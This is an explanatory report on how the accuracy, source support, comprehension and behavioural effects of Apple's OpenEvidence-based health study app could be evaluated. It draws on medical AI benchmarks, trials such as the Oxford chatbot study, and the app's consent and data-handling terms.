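After the iPhone removes identifying details, the question apparently goes through a third-party cloud provider to OpenEvidence, according to Technopolis News. OpenEvidence then searches the medical literature. Its standard service accepts ordinary sentences instead of keywords, even a long description of a patient with several conditions. It returns a summary of the research with linked references, according to the product review *OpenEvidence*.

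The search can go wrong even if every article it finds is sound. Trials of magnesium for leg cramps have had conflicting results in pregnant women and mostly disappointing ones in older adults. If a 70-year-old man asks about his cramps and the search returns a trial in which magnesium helped pregnant women, the model can summarize and link to the trial correctly and still mislead him.

It is less clear who puts the answer into plain language. ABC News reports that Apple's technology does it. Apple credits OpenEvidence with the AI and itself with the "research experience", which may or may not include the rewording. An Apple model could be rewriting OpenEvidence's answer, or Apple could be instructing OpenEvidence's model to write plainly.

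Rewriting a finished answer would be riskier, because the second model might not have access to the articles behind it. Suppose a trial finds that a drug lowers the five-year risk of a heart attack from 2% to 1.4%. A summary for doctors might include only the 30% drop in relative risk. "This drug cuts your risk by almost a third" is a fair translation, but many readers would expect a bigger benefit than six fewer heart attacks per 1,000 people. A model given only the 30% figure can't supply the absolute reduction, which is more useful.

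Plain language also tends to lose qualifications, so "was associated with" easily becomes "causes". A warning about a specific level of kidney function may become one about "kidney problems", and someone with mildly reduced function may not realize it applies to them.

Small error rates add up over these steps. In an invented example, if 95% of OpenEvidence's drafts were right and rewording spoiled 3% of those, about 92% of the final answers would be right. The evaluations described below tested OpenEvidence's own answers, without any rewording by Apple, so their results don't measure the study app's accuracy.

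### What there is to grade

An answer can be good in one way and bad in another, so researchers would need to score at least six things separately.

| Part of quality | What to check | Who can judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Are the medical statements true? | Clinicians |
| Completeness | Is anything missing that would change what the person should do? | Clinicians |
| Support | Does the linked article back up the statement? | People trained to read medical research |
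| Relevance | Does the answer fit this person's question and situation? | Participants, with clinicians checking for overlooked medical details |
| Clarity | Is the answer easy to read? | Participants |
| Urgency | Does the answer send people to care when they need it? | Clinicians |

For example, a man who takes blood pressure tablets asks if he can use ibuprofen for his back. The app replies that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, so he should take it for as short a time as possible, and links to a trial of ibuprofen for headaches. The reply is correct, clear and relevant, and the man would probably give it five stars. But it is incomplete, because it doesn't mention that ibuprofen can damage the kidneys in combination with some blood pressure drugs. The headache trial also doesn't support the claim about blood pressure.

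Catching such faults takes experts. Apple didn't mention having clinicians grade answers when it announced the study, though it may still plan to. OpenEvidence reportedly deletes each question and answer within 24 hours, so clinicians would have to work from copies that Apple keeps.

### Exam scores and small studies

OpenEvidence has announced that its AI was the first to score 100% on the United States Medical Licensing Examination, which doctors take to qualify for practice. In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) tested OpenEvidence on 500 questions from MedQA, a collection of questions in the style of that exam. OpenEvidence answered 448 correctly (89.6%), and OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 481.

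The margin of error is about 3 points, so chance doesn't explain the difference from 100%. The company may have used easier questions or another version of its system. According to Bruce, an OpenEvidence model released in September 2026 also got the first perfect score on a medical AI benchmark.

Exam scores are a poor guide to how well the study app answers, because an exam question supplies the relevant facts and a list of possible answers. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed how much this helps in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*. All ten AI systems they tested got at least 97.5% on single-answer questions about medical guidelines, but the best system earned only 66% of the available points on 852 open-ended cases. OpenEvidence came seventh with 36%. The materials were in Chinese, which may have put OpenEvidence, an American tool, at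 a disadvantage.

In *Promise or Precaution*, eleven clinicians in six countries used OpenEvidence to look up ten common conditions and produced 80 evaluations. They rated about 88% of the searches as completely or almost entirely accurate. Scores were lower for comprehensiveness (73%) and for argument and evidence (75%). The clinicians were the paper's authors and knew which tool they were rating.

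A high average can also hide a few very bad answers. *Grounded in Consensus, In Step With Emerging Science* (2026) compared OpenEvidence with a chatbot its researchers built for long COVID. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, graded answers to 50 questions on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages were nearly the same, 4.27 for OpenEvidence and 4.31 for the new chatbot. But three of OpenEvidence's answers received the lowest possible score on at least one criterion, and none of the new chatbot's did. With so few questions, OpenEvidence's true rate of such answers could be from about 1% to 17%. If Apple publishes only an average rating, readers won't know whether the study app has the same problem.

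### How HealthBench works

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, tests open-ended answers. Physicians write a scoring rubric for each question, listing what a good answer should do and which mistakes it should avoid. Each item has a point value, which is negative for mistakes.

score = points earned / total positive points available

Suppose a woman writes that one side of her father's face has suddenly drooped, a possible sign of stroke. A rubric might give 10 points for telling her to call an ambulance, 6 for describing other signs of stroke and 4 for telling her to note when it started. It might deduct 8 for suggesting aspirin, which can make some strokes worse. An answer that does all three but also suggests aspirin would earn 12 of 20 points, or 60%.

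A score of 60% for this answer is debatable. Zhao and colleagues used a stricter rule in their own benchmark, giving zero to any answer with a safety-critical error. That rule seems better suited to an app for the public, since dangerous advice about aspirin could harm a user even when the advice about ambulances is good.

Vishwanath and colleagues tested two tools for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, and three general models on 500 HealthBench questions. The study later appeared in *Nature Medicine* with newer general models, and TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reported the new scores.

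| System | MedQA, Dec. 2025 | MedQA, June 2026 | HealthBench, Dec. 2025 | HealthBench, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, then GPT-5.2 | 96.2 | 94.2 | 97.0 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, then 3.1 Pro | 94.6 | 97.4 | 90.5 | 79.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, then Opus 4.6 | 91.4 | 90.2 | 87.7 | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 89.6 | 74.3 | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 88.4 | 75.2 | 61.3 |

The two clinical tools have identical MedQA scores in both versions, so the researchers probably reused their earlier answers. If they did the same for HealthBench, the drop of 12 to 14 points must come from a change in grading. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded the answers alone in the first version. According to Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, a panel of three AI models graded them in the second. HealthBench scores are therefore hard to compare between studies, even for the same system.

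Reusing the answers would also have made the comparison unfair to OpenEvidence. The researchers collected its answers in September 2025, months before the general models in the June version came out. All of these systems are now out of date.

The scores for particular kinds of questions are more informative for the study app. In the first version, the clinical tools did significantly worse than the general models on emergency referrals and on adapting their language to the reader's expertise. This isn't surprising, because the tools are made for doctors, who don't need advice on when to seek care. But a consumer app needs both abilities. If OpenEvidence is still weak at them, Apple's guardrails and plain-language rewording have to make up for it.

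HealthBench has other weaknesses as a test of the study app. General models may have seen the questions and scoring criteria during training, which would increase their scores. Spichak reported that peer reviewers of the *Nature Medicine* paper raised this problem. The researchers also used only questions that need a single reply, so the scores don't measure how well a system asks for missing details and uses them.

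Longer answers also score higher on rubrics, because they have more chances to include the items on the rubric. When Zhao and colleagues told two models to write in more detail, the models' scores on a similar rubric rose. Most people with a health question would prefer a short answer. If Apple makes the app's answers shorter and clearer, the app's score could fall even though participants are better off.

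### What doctors prefer

The *Nature Medicine* paper added 100 real questions from physicians to address the reviewers' concern. Three physicians from a group of 12 judged each answer without knowing which system had written it. They preferred the general models. OpenEvidence did about as well as the AI summaries in Google Search.

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) reported the opposite result the same month. They used 620 questions that physicians asked OpenEvidence, lightly reworded for privacy. Each of 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty and chose the better one, again without knowing which system wrote which. The general models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8.

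The researchers measured the result as a win difference:

win difference = share of comparisons won − share lost

OpenEvidence had a win difference of 25 points for accuracy, 30 for clinical usefulness and 31 for completeness. Against GPT-5.5, for example, doctors found OpenEvidence more accurate in 45% of comparisons and less accurate in 15%, and rated the two about equal in the rest. OpenEvidence still led by 17 points on accuracy when its answer was the shorter one, so longer answers don't fully explain its lead. Its accuracy lead shrank to 10 points when only cases where doctors thought one answer was much more accurate were counted.

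A win difference doesn't show how often answers are right, because the better answer in a pair wins even if both are right or both are wrong.

Both studies have possible conflicts of interest. OpenEvidence helped Feng and colleagues plan their data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians. However, none of the researchers work for the company, and the statistician analyzed the results without knowing which system was which. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians OpenEvidence emailed completed the evaluation. Roughly half of these respondents already used OpenEvidence, and they favored it more strongly than the other respondents did.

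OpenEvidence has called for the *Nature Medicine* paper to be retracted. The company claims that the researchers wanted access to its system for a competing product and published the paper after being refused. Eric Oermann, the senior researcher, told Spichak that he stands by the study and had disclosed the relevant interests. In the 2025 version, he disclosed consulting for Google, which makes Gemini.

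The conflicts may matter less than the choice of questions. The 100 questions in the *Nature Medicine* paper came from an organization's internal version of ChatGPT, according to Feng and colleagues. Each study took its questions from one kind of tool and found that the same kind gave better answers. Doctors may send each tool the questions it handles well. Adam Rodman, a physician who uses both kinds, told Spichak he looks up simple facts such as drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes tricky cases to a general model.

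However, this can't explain everything, because Feng and colleagues also used 187 HealthBench questions, and doctors still preferred OpenEvidence on accuracy by 14 points. OpenEvidence may have improved between September 2025 and June 2026. The doctors were also choosing the answer most useful to a doctor, while HealthBench includes questions from patients and gives credit for explaining things to them.

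Neither set of doctors' questions resembles what participants in Apple's study will ask. One sample question from OpenEvidence is "What size distinguishes a pulmonary nodule from a pulmonary mass?" A patient is more likely to ask whether the spot on their scan is cancer. Feng and colleagues also left out follow-up questions. Patients may need these more than doctors do because they don't know which details to mention at first.

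The evaluation by Feng and colleagues does suggest that it would be practical for Apple to have clinicians grade answers. Half of the comparisons took the doctors about two minutes or less. At that pace, it would take three doctors about 530 hours in total to each grade all 5,000 answers in the earlier example. Apple would need more than one grader per answer because doctors often disagree. On the evaluation's five-point scale, two doctors who rated the same pair of answers were within one point of each other about 75% of the time, compared with about half the time if they had picked ratings at random.

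AI graders would be cheaper still, but they have their own biases. Feng and colleagues had the three general models repeat the doctors' task. The models generally agreed with the doctors on which system was best but differed on the rest of the ranking, and GPT-5.5 strongly favored its own answers. Apple could use AI to grade most answers if doctors checked a random sample of the grades.

### Do the sources support the answers?

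Some claims in an answer have no citation link, and some links don't support the claim they're cited for. Suppose an answer makes ten claims. Eight have a link, and six of those links support the claim. Then 75% of the links are good, but only 60% of the claims have a link that supports them. An app could raise the first figure by linking only its safest claims, so researchers should report both.

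Doctors gave OpenEvidence its best marks for its sources. In the evaluation by Feng and colleagues, it led by 39 points on source quality when doctors saw only the text, and by 59 when they also saw the citations. But the doctors judged which answer had the more authoritative sources and which was easier to verify, and a link to *The New England Journal of Medicine* would look authoritative even if the article was about something else. They didn't have to check whether an article supported the answer, and two minutes isn't long enough to read the articles behind two answers.

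Zhao and colleagues came closer to testing whether sources support the answers. In one part of their benchmark, an answer earned points for stating the medical rule that applied to the patient and naming a source for it. The ten systems earned 17% of the points on average, and the best earned 34%. Some systems lost points because they gave reasonable advice without naming a source, so the low scores don't mean that most citations are wrong.

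Rewording could also make correct citations misleading. Suppose OpenEvidence cites one trial to show that a drug lowers blood pressure and another to show that it causes fewer falls than an older drug. If Apple's software merges the two claims into one sentence with both links at the end, a reader who opens the first link will find nothing about falls. To find where such errors arise, graders would need to see both OpenEvidence's draft and the final answer.

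### What personal data can add

Of all the HealthKit data, lab results probably have the most to offer, because a number that looks normal by itself can mean something in combination with others. For example, doctors use the FIB-4 index to estimate the risk of scarring in the liver:

FIB-4 = (age × AST) / (platelets × √ALT)

AST and ALT are liver enzymes in the blood, and platelets are the cells that help it clot. A 50-year-old with fatty liver disease might have an AST of 40, an ALT of 36 and a platelet count of 200. Many labs would mark all three as normal. But the index is (50 × 40) / (200 × 6), or about 1.7, and anything from 1.3 up usually calls for further tests. An app with access to the results could detect this, while a general answer about fatty liver would at most mention the index.

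Current AI systems often fail to take this last step. Zhao and colleagues gave the ten systems 365 real lab reports without saying what was wrong with the patient. On average, the systems earned 77% of the points for picking out the important information, but only 39% for calculations and 16% for recommendations. OpenEvidence had the highest scores overall (45%) and for calculations (62%). This is the most encouraging result for Apple's choice of partner, since participants can share lab results with the study app.

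Watch data are more plentiful than lab results but noisier. Suppose a woman's resting heart rate varies randomly from day to day around 70 beats per minute, with a standard deviation of 3. The standard deviation of her weekly average is then 3 / √7, or about 1.1, and that of the difference between two weekly averages is about 1.6. Two weekly averages will therefore differ by more than 3 beats per minute about 6% of the time by chance.

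If the app pointed out every such change, she would get about three false alarms a year about her heart rate. With ten different measurements, she would get more than 30. Real readings often cause more false alarms than this, because a cold or a stressful week affects several days in a row. She might also get a new watch that measures slightly differently, or stop wearing her watch at night, and the app could mistake either for a change in her health.

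Longer records reduce the effect of random noise, since an average over three months is much steadier than one over a week, but they don't correct a biased measurement. A watch that always overestimates a user's sleep by 40 minutes will still do so after five years, and the app may report that she sleeps well when she doesn't.

Apple has supported research into what such data can reveal. According to a study described in 9to5Mac's *Apple’s newest AI model flags health conditions with up to 92% accuracy* (2025), data on behavior, including movement, sleep and exercise, can be an especially strong health signal. The 92% in the title is the model's best result, not its typical one. For a condition that affects one person in 100, about nine in ten of the model's warnings would be false even if it were right for 92% of people with the condition and 92% of people without it. Spotting a pattern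 is also a different skill from explaining to someone what it means for them.

### Testing whether the data help

An answer can seem personal without being any more useful. If the app writes "Your resting heart rate averaged 78 last week" and then gives the exercise advice it gives everyone, a participant may still rate the answer as more relevant. Researchers could check for this by giving the app the same question with another person's readings. If the advice stays the same when the readings are very different, the app probably isn't basing its advice on them.

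People who share their data differ from those who don't, so comparing the two groups can't show whether the data help. Comparing the same people before and after they start sharing can't show this either, because someone may decide to share when she gets a worrying lab result, which will also change the questions she asks.

Researchers could easily measure how the data affects correctness and completeness without depending on who shares. They could take a question from someone who has agreed to share her data and have the app answer it twice, once with the data and once without. Clinicians who know her readings could then grade both answers without being told which is which. Because the person and the question are the same, any consistent difference must come from the data. The participant would see only one of the answers, so measuring how relevant it seems to her would still require random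 assignment.

The clinicians should also count the cases where personal data made an answer worse. If the data improved 20% of answers and harmed 5%, the average would rise, but the kind of harm in the 5% would matter a lot. Unnecessary worry about a bad week of sleep is unpleasant, but it would be much worse if the app told someone with chest pain that he didn't need to see a doctor because his heart rate looked normal.

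## Whether people understand the answers and act on them

A correct answer can still harm someone who misreads it. John Brownstein, the Harvard professor who commented on the launch for ABC News, said that "accurate answers aren't always useful" and that confusing or incomplete information can delay care. For example, a man with a swollen calf may read that most swelling comes from minor injuries and stop before the sentence about blood clots.

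### The Oxford trial

The main evidence for this concern is the Oxford trial that ABC News cited, which Bean and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026) reports that the researchers worked with doctors to write ten medical scenarios, from a common cold to life-threatening bleeding on the brain. Daily Sabah's *AI chatbots no better than traditional sources for health advice* gives two other examples, a headache after a night of drinking and a new mother's exhaustion.

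The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to use an AI model or their usual resources, such as a search engine, the National Health Service website or their own experience. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+. For each medical scenario, participants had to say what they thought the condition was and what they would do about it. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table combines figures from Reuters and from Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

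| | Models alone | People using the models | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% | over 40% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | under 44.2% | no significant difference from people using the models |

ABC News' figures of nearly 95% and less than 35% are correct, but they cover only the first row. The gap in the second row is about 12 points, compared with 60 in the first. The second row matters more for health, because someone with bleeding on the brain needs to get to a hospital whether or not they can name the condition. The models alone chose the wrong level of care in more than 40% of cases, so even a person who described everything perfectly and followed the advice would often have sought the wrong level of care.

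Press reports disagree about whether the control group did better. DHInsights reported that neither result differed statistically from the control group's, but also that the control group had 1.76 times higher odds of identifying a relevant condition. Adam Mahdi, who runs the Oxford lab behind the trial, told Science News that the difference in identifying conditions was statistically meaningful. So the control group seems to have been better at identifying the condition and about equally good at deciding what to do.

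If 34.5% of the AI users identified the condition, their odds were 0.345 / 0.655, or 0.53. A group with 1.76 times those odds would have odds of 0.93, which means about 48% of its members identified the condition. That share is about 40% higher than the AI users' share, rather than the 76% that the odds ratio might suggest.

### Why the chatbots didn't help more

ABC News attributed the low score to people "trying to understand dense guidance", while the researchers put more emphasis on what people told the chatbots. They studied about 30 conversations in detail and found that participants often gave incomplete or wrong information. The models also sometimes gave misleading replies, and some participants ignored a correct diagnosis.

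In one example, two people described symptoms of the same kind of bleeding on the brain to GPT-4o, including a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One said they had suddenly developed the "worst headache ever" and got the correct advice, which was to seek immediate help. The other called it a "terrible" headache and got advice to lie down in a dark room, which could have been fatal even if they understood it perfectly.

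This explanation is less certain than the main result because it is based on only 30 conversations. If a problem appeared in half of them, the margin of error would be about 18 percentage points. The explanation may also account for why the control group was better at identifying conditions, since a web page about headaches lists warning signs that a person might not think to mention to a chatbot.

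Apple emphasizes approachable language, which helps people understand the answers but doesn't help them describe their symptoms. If poor descriptions are the bigger problem, the study app would also have to ask follow-up questions, and Apple hasn't said whether it does. HealthKit data could supply some missing facts, such as a recent rise in heart rate, but a watch doesn't record how bad a headache is.

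Sorin and Klang (2026) pointed out in *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* that the participants weren't ill. Real patients know their symptoms better than someone who has just read a script, but they don't have a doctor's list of the relevant facts in front of them, so it is hard to say which group would do better.

### Newer models and experiments

The models in the Oxford trial were state of the art in late 2024. Mahdi argued that they were already so accurate that it would be hard to improve their medical knowledge. That is a fair point about identifying conditions, but the models chose the right level of care only 56% of the time, which left a lot of room for improvement.

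OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, a more recent product, also had trouble with this. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of how AI systems advise patients on seeking care, cites a study in which the service recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. The study used written cases, so its results are most comparable to the "models alone" column above. The service may have improved since.

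Some developers have tried to fix the other half of the problem by having the chatbot ask more questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) tested Google's Wayfinding AI, which asks for context before it answers. Participants in a 130-person experiment preferred it to the standard model on helpfulness, tailoring and efficiency. In interviews, people valued the questions even when they delayed the answer by several turns. This suggests an app can ask for more detail without annoying people too much. The experiment measured what people thought of the conversations, so it doesn't show whether they made better decisions afterwards.

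The Oxford team plans to run similar studies in other countries and languages, and over time. Repeating the original study with current models would be especially useful because its design measures the whole process, from a person's description to their decision.

### How to test comprehension

A woman who takes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, asks whether she can start taking calcium tablets. The app replies that she can, but should take the two at least four hours apart, because calcium reduces how much of the hormone her body absorbs. Researchers could check in several ways whether she has understood this.

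| Method | What they might ask her | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity rating | Was this answer clear? | She is sure she understood but has misread it |
| Restating | How would you explain this advice to a friend? | She repeats the words without knowing how to apply them |
| Quiz | How long should you wait between the two tablets? | She knows the number but not why it matters |
| Next step | You take your thyroid tablet at 7 a.m. When could you take the calcium? | She gets it wrong, and the reason is unclear |

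The clarity rating is the only one of these that doesn't test comprehension. If she read only as far as "you can", she would probably give the answer five stars. An answer that left out the four hours would be shorter and might get an even better rating.

Researchers sometimes use such ratings anyway. *Application of artificial intelligence as postoperative support for patients undergoing thoracic surgery* listed the patient's understanding as part of its main outcome, but the 35 patients who evaluated ChatGPT's answers rated whether each was "clear and easy to understand". The researchers counted a 4 or 5 out of 5 as clear language.

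Doctors and nurses already ask patients to restate what they were told, a method they call "teach-back". It reveals mistakes that nobody thought to write a quiz question about, but someone has to score each reply. Quizzes are easier to score, though people can guess. The next-step question comes closest to measuring what people would do with an answer, and the Oxford trial used a version of it. However, a wrong choice in that trial could have come from a bad description, bad advice or a misreading. To measure comprehension alone, researchers should score people against the answer they received, even if it was wrong.

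People may also know the right reply before they read the answer. *DischargeBench* (2026), which tests how well AI models explain hospital discharge instructions, avoided this by using simulated patients. It withheld the discharge note's clinical details from the simulated patients, then questioned them after they had talked to the model. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored only 0.72 out of 1 for patient comprehension. It covered only about 70% of the required topics, so the score may partly reflect information the patients never received.

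With real people, researchers can ask the same question before and after the answer and correct for guessing. If a question has *k* options and everyone who doesn't know picks one at random, then

share who know = (share correct − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

If readers who don't know the answer to a four-option question guess at random, 40% correct beforehand would mean that 20% knew, and 70% correct afterwards would mean that 60% did. The answer they read would have taught 40% of them something, which is more than the 30-point rise in the raw score.

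### What the study is known to use

The accuracy and relevance ratings that Inquisitr described don't measure whether people understand the answers, and neither do the optional comments. The surveys could include quizzes or questions about next steps, but Apple didn't publish the surveys' contents at launch.

If the surveys are monthly, as Technopolis News reported, a question about an answer from three weeks ago would mostly test memory. The app could instead ask one question right after a small random share of answers. A person or a program would have to write a suitable question for each of these answers, and a badly written one would make people look confused when they weren't.

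It would be easier to show everyone the same few invented answers and ask what the person in the example should do next. The researchers could also randomly give half the participants OpenEvidence's wording for doctors and the other half Apple's plain version. If 50% chose the right step after the doctors' version and 75% after Apple's, the rewording would be worthwhile. Participants might read an invented answer less carefully than one about their own health, but this would affect both versions.

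### What people do after reading an answer

Many people consult a chatbot before deciding whether to get care. *CARE-Bench* cites a 2026 KFF poll in which 32% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider, which works out to about 13% of all US adults.

The timing of the questions makes the decision harder. In a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, also cited in *CARE-Bench*, nearly one in five involved the person's own symptoms or condition. Symptom questions became more common in the evening and at night, when most doctors' offices are closed, so the choice is often between an emergency room and waiting until morning.

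Some people skip a doctor's visit they need and others make one they don't, so Apple can't judge the app by whether participants see doctors more or less often. Imagine 1,000 people with a worrying symptom, 100 of whom need a doctor. Without the app, 60 of those 100 go, along with 300 of the other 900. With the app, 80 of the 100 go, along with 280 of the 900. The total is 360 visits either way, even though 20 more people got care they needed and 20 fewer made an unnecessary visit. Researchers could detect this improvement only if they knew who needed a doctor.

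Much of the earlier research didn't observe behavior. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, found that studies of symptom assessment relied largely on what people said they intended to do. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analyzed 116,890 completed sessions on a public symptom checker, which recorded the advice and what users said they planned to do next, but not whether they did it. Someone who plans to call a doctor may not do so if they feel better the next morning.

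Apple could do better than this because it will be in contact with the same people for months. It could use three kinds of data.

**Self-reports** are the easiest data to collect. The app could ask users what they plan to do, then ask two weeks later what they did. This would show how often people follow through, but they may misremember, and they can't know what they would have done without the app. People who like the app may also credit it for decisions they had already made.

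**Activity readings** don't depend on memory, but they cover only people who share them and only some kinds of behavior. An iPhone can count steps but can't detect whether someone has cut down on salt. The readings can also make the app look effective when it isn't. Suppose a man who usually walks 6,000 steps a day has a lazy week at 4,000, feels guilty and asks the app how to get fitter. The next week he is back at 6,000, a 50% rise that would probably have happened anyway. Averaging over many people doesn't help if they tend to ask after a bad week.

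A randomized comparison would solve this. If the app gave 5,000 people a specific walking plan and another 5,000 general advice, both groups would include people recovering from a bad week. If individual changes in daily steps had a standard deviation of 2,500, the margin of error for the difference between the groups would be about 100 steps a day, or roughly a minute of walking. The study could then detect effects too small to matter much for anyone's health.

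Visit records would be the best evidence of whether people got care, but Apple hasn't announced that it will collect them from doctors or insurers. Shared lab results could partly substitute for them, since a new blood test usually means that someone saw a clinician. But many visits don't involve a test, so a missing result would be weak evidence that someone didn't get care. Even complete visit records wouldn't show that the app caused a visit, because a woman who asks about a lump on Monday and sees her doctor on Tuesday may have booked the appointment before she asked.

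Without a comparison group, none of the three can show how much of a change is due to the app, but they could still reveal serious failures. If several people asked about the same symptom, received reassurance and reported an emergency a few days later, the researchers should read the app's answers even if they can't prove cause and effect.

### Preparing for a doctor's visit

Preparing for a visit seems to be one of the less common reasons to use AI. In West Health-Gallup survey data, 9% of respondents had used it for this in the past 30 days, compared with 24% for nutrition or exercise. EMARKETER reported a higher figure from the Rock Health survey, 28% of people who use chatbots for health, but that figure also covers questions about insurance and costs.

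The argument for preparing for a visit is that visits are short, patients forget things, and a doctor who doesn't have to spend ten minutes establishing the facts can use that time to discuss the decision. Patients may also leave out what worries them most. Sorin and Klang describe interviews with patients and doctors in which short visits, differing priorities and embarrassment made it harder to discuss patients' concerns.

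The largest of the newer trials supports part of this. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot called PreA at two hospitals in western China. The researchers randomly assigned patients to see a specialist after using PreA alone, after using it with staff help, or without using it, and analyzed results for 2,069 people. PreA asked about the patient's symptoms and history for about three and a half minutes, then sent the specialist a report with possible diagnoses and tests.

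Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used PreA on their own and 4.41 minutes for those who didn't use it. Doctors spent about 11 seconds longer reading the report, so the net saving was about 65 seconds per patient. Patients rated ease of communication at 3.99 out of 5 with PreA and 3.44 without. Staff help made no significant difference, which suggests people could use the chatbot without it.

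The doctors also found PreA's reports more helpful, rating them 3.69 out of 5, compared with 1.73 for the control group's reports. This was an easy comparison for PreA, because the control reports contained only the patient's age and sex. Of the 111 specialists, 86 thought PreA improved communication with patients.

Tao and colleagues found no detectable difference between the two groups' clinical notes, including diagnoses and treatment plans. This should reassure anyone worried that doctors will copy whatever a chatbot suggests. The trial found that patients got treatment faster and felt better about the conversation, but not that their treatment changed. A minute is a big saving in a four-minute consultation, but an American patient with a longer appointment might not notice it.

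Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a similar idea in Boston. One hundred patients chatted with AMIE, a Google system, up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Their doctors received the transcript and a summary and found them helpful for preparing. Patients were satisfied, and their attitudes toward AI improved.

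The study had no control group, and its patients had much more support than Apple's participants will have. A physician watched every chat live and corrected any errors with the patient immediately afterwards. The study also excluded emergencies and mental health problems, and patients couldn't use a cell phone for the chat. Recruitment was slow, so the researchers raised the payment from $25 to $50.

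Sorin and Klang report that the 20 patients interviewed after the AMIE study had used the chat to organize what they wanted to discuss. The ten clinicians interviewed, who had seen the most study patients, said patients arrived with clearer thoughts and questions, which left more of the visit for concerns, advice and treatment options.

In both trials, the doctor received the information directly, but participants in Apple's study would apparently have to bring it themselves. A doctor shown a screenshot from an unfamiliar chatbot also doesn't know what the patient typed, what the chatbot left out or whether anyone has checked it. The favorable interviews may not apply there.

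A German project is closer to what Apple could offer. *Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication* (Hasani, Richter and colleagues, 2025) describes plans for two randomized trials at a hospital in Dresden. Neurosurgery patients would get plain-language versions of their medical documents before talking to the doctor. The trials would test whether understanding the documents improves the conversation, even if the doctor learns nothing new. Unlike in Apple's app, medical staff would check the plain-language versions before patients received them.

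### The case for a shared tool

In the Apple press release, Robert Wachter argues that patients and doctors should use versions of the same tool. His argument is about more than preparation. A doctor who knows OpenEvidence would recognize the sources behind a patient's answer and could look up the technical version. If a patient has read that she should try physiotherapy before surgery, and the doctor's tool cites the same trial, they can discuss whether it applies to her instead of arguing over whose source is better.

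This seems most useful for the awkward screenshot. It would work only if the doctor uses OpenEvidence and the two versions agree. If Apple's rewording turned "may reduce pain in some patients" into "reduces pain", the doctor would have to correct an answer that supposedly came from their own tool.

The doctor is also a weaker check on the app if both rely on the same tool. If the app is wrong 5% of the time, and the doctor uses a different source that is also wrong 5% of the time, both will be wrong in only 0.25% of cases, provided their errors are unrelated. If they use the same tool, both could be wrong in up to 5% of cases. The doctor's training would help them catch some of these errors, but when they missed one, the patient would see two matching answers and might reasonably take the second as confirmation.

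Neither PreA nor AMIE tested this argument, because the doctors received a chatbot's report and didn't use a matching tool of their own. Apple could test it by randomly giving some patients an answer with a link that opens the doctor's version.

Asking patients whether they felt prepared wouldn't be enough to judge any of this. Sorin and Klang suggest asking patients separately what they hope to discuss, then checking whether those concerns appear in the AI's summary. Apple could ask participants to list their concerns before an appointment and find out afterwards which ones the doctor addressed.

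The app would also have to compete with much simpler methods. In a study of 224 patients and 20 family physicians that Sorin and Klang describe, doctors who asked whether there was "something else" the patient wanted to discuss left fewer concerns unaddressed than in their earlier visits, and the visits didn't get longer.

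## Consent and what happens to the data

### What participants agree to

Participants sign an informed consent form that covers the whole study. They choose separately on their iPhone whether to share each type of HealthKit data, so someone can share their sleep data but withhold their lab results.

When an app requests a type of data that the iPhone's owner has refused to share, it receives no readings, just as if none existed. This protects the owner, because refusing to share pregnancy data could itself suggest a pregnancy. It also means that researchers can't easily tell whether a person refused or doesn't own a watch.

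In its press release, Apple says participants control whether to share "any HealthKit metrics or survey responses". That list doesn't include typed questions, so the only sure way to keep a question out of the study is not to ask it. Typed questions may be the most revealing data in the study. "Could this rash be syphilis?" reveals far more about a person than a resting heart rate of 78.

The consent form matters more than the press release. Apple has a general privacy policy for its health study apps, last updated in November 2020, under which the form prevails wherever the two conflict. The policy covers all of the company's health research apps, so it presumably covers this one. It leaves several important points to the form:

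- what categories of data the study collects
- which organizations belong to the study team and may have access
- whether Apple can reuse the data in other studies
- whether outside researchers can see any of it
- how long the study keeps the data
- how to withdraw

The policy predates today's chatbots, and its examples of study data include contact details, medical history and heart readings but not conversations. Conversations would fall under "other information", which the consent form has to describe, so anyone thinking of joining can check for that description before signing.

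The privacy label on an app's App Store page is a weaker source because developers fill in the labels for their own apps. The page for Apple's Research app, for example, presents its label as what "the developer, Apple, indicated".

### The path of a question

Suppose a man types, "I had surgery for acromegaly in Harlow Falls on March 3. When will my rings fit again?" Acromegaly is a rare hormone disorder that enlarges the hands and feet. The table shows what happens to his question at each step in the system, though the evidence is better for some steps than for others.

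| Where | What happens to the question | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| His iPhone | Software removes identifying details | Press reports of what Apple said |
| Outside cloud provider | It receives the anonymized question | Technopolis News, citing Apple |
| OpenEvidence | Its AI finds sources and produces an answer | Apple's press release |
| Apple's software | It puts the answer into plain language | ABC News, citing Apple |
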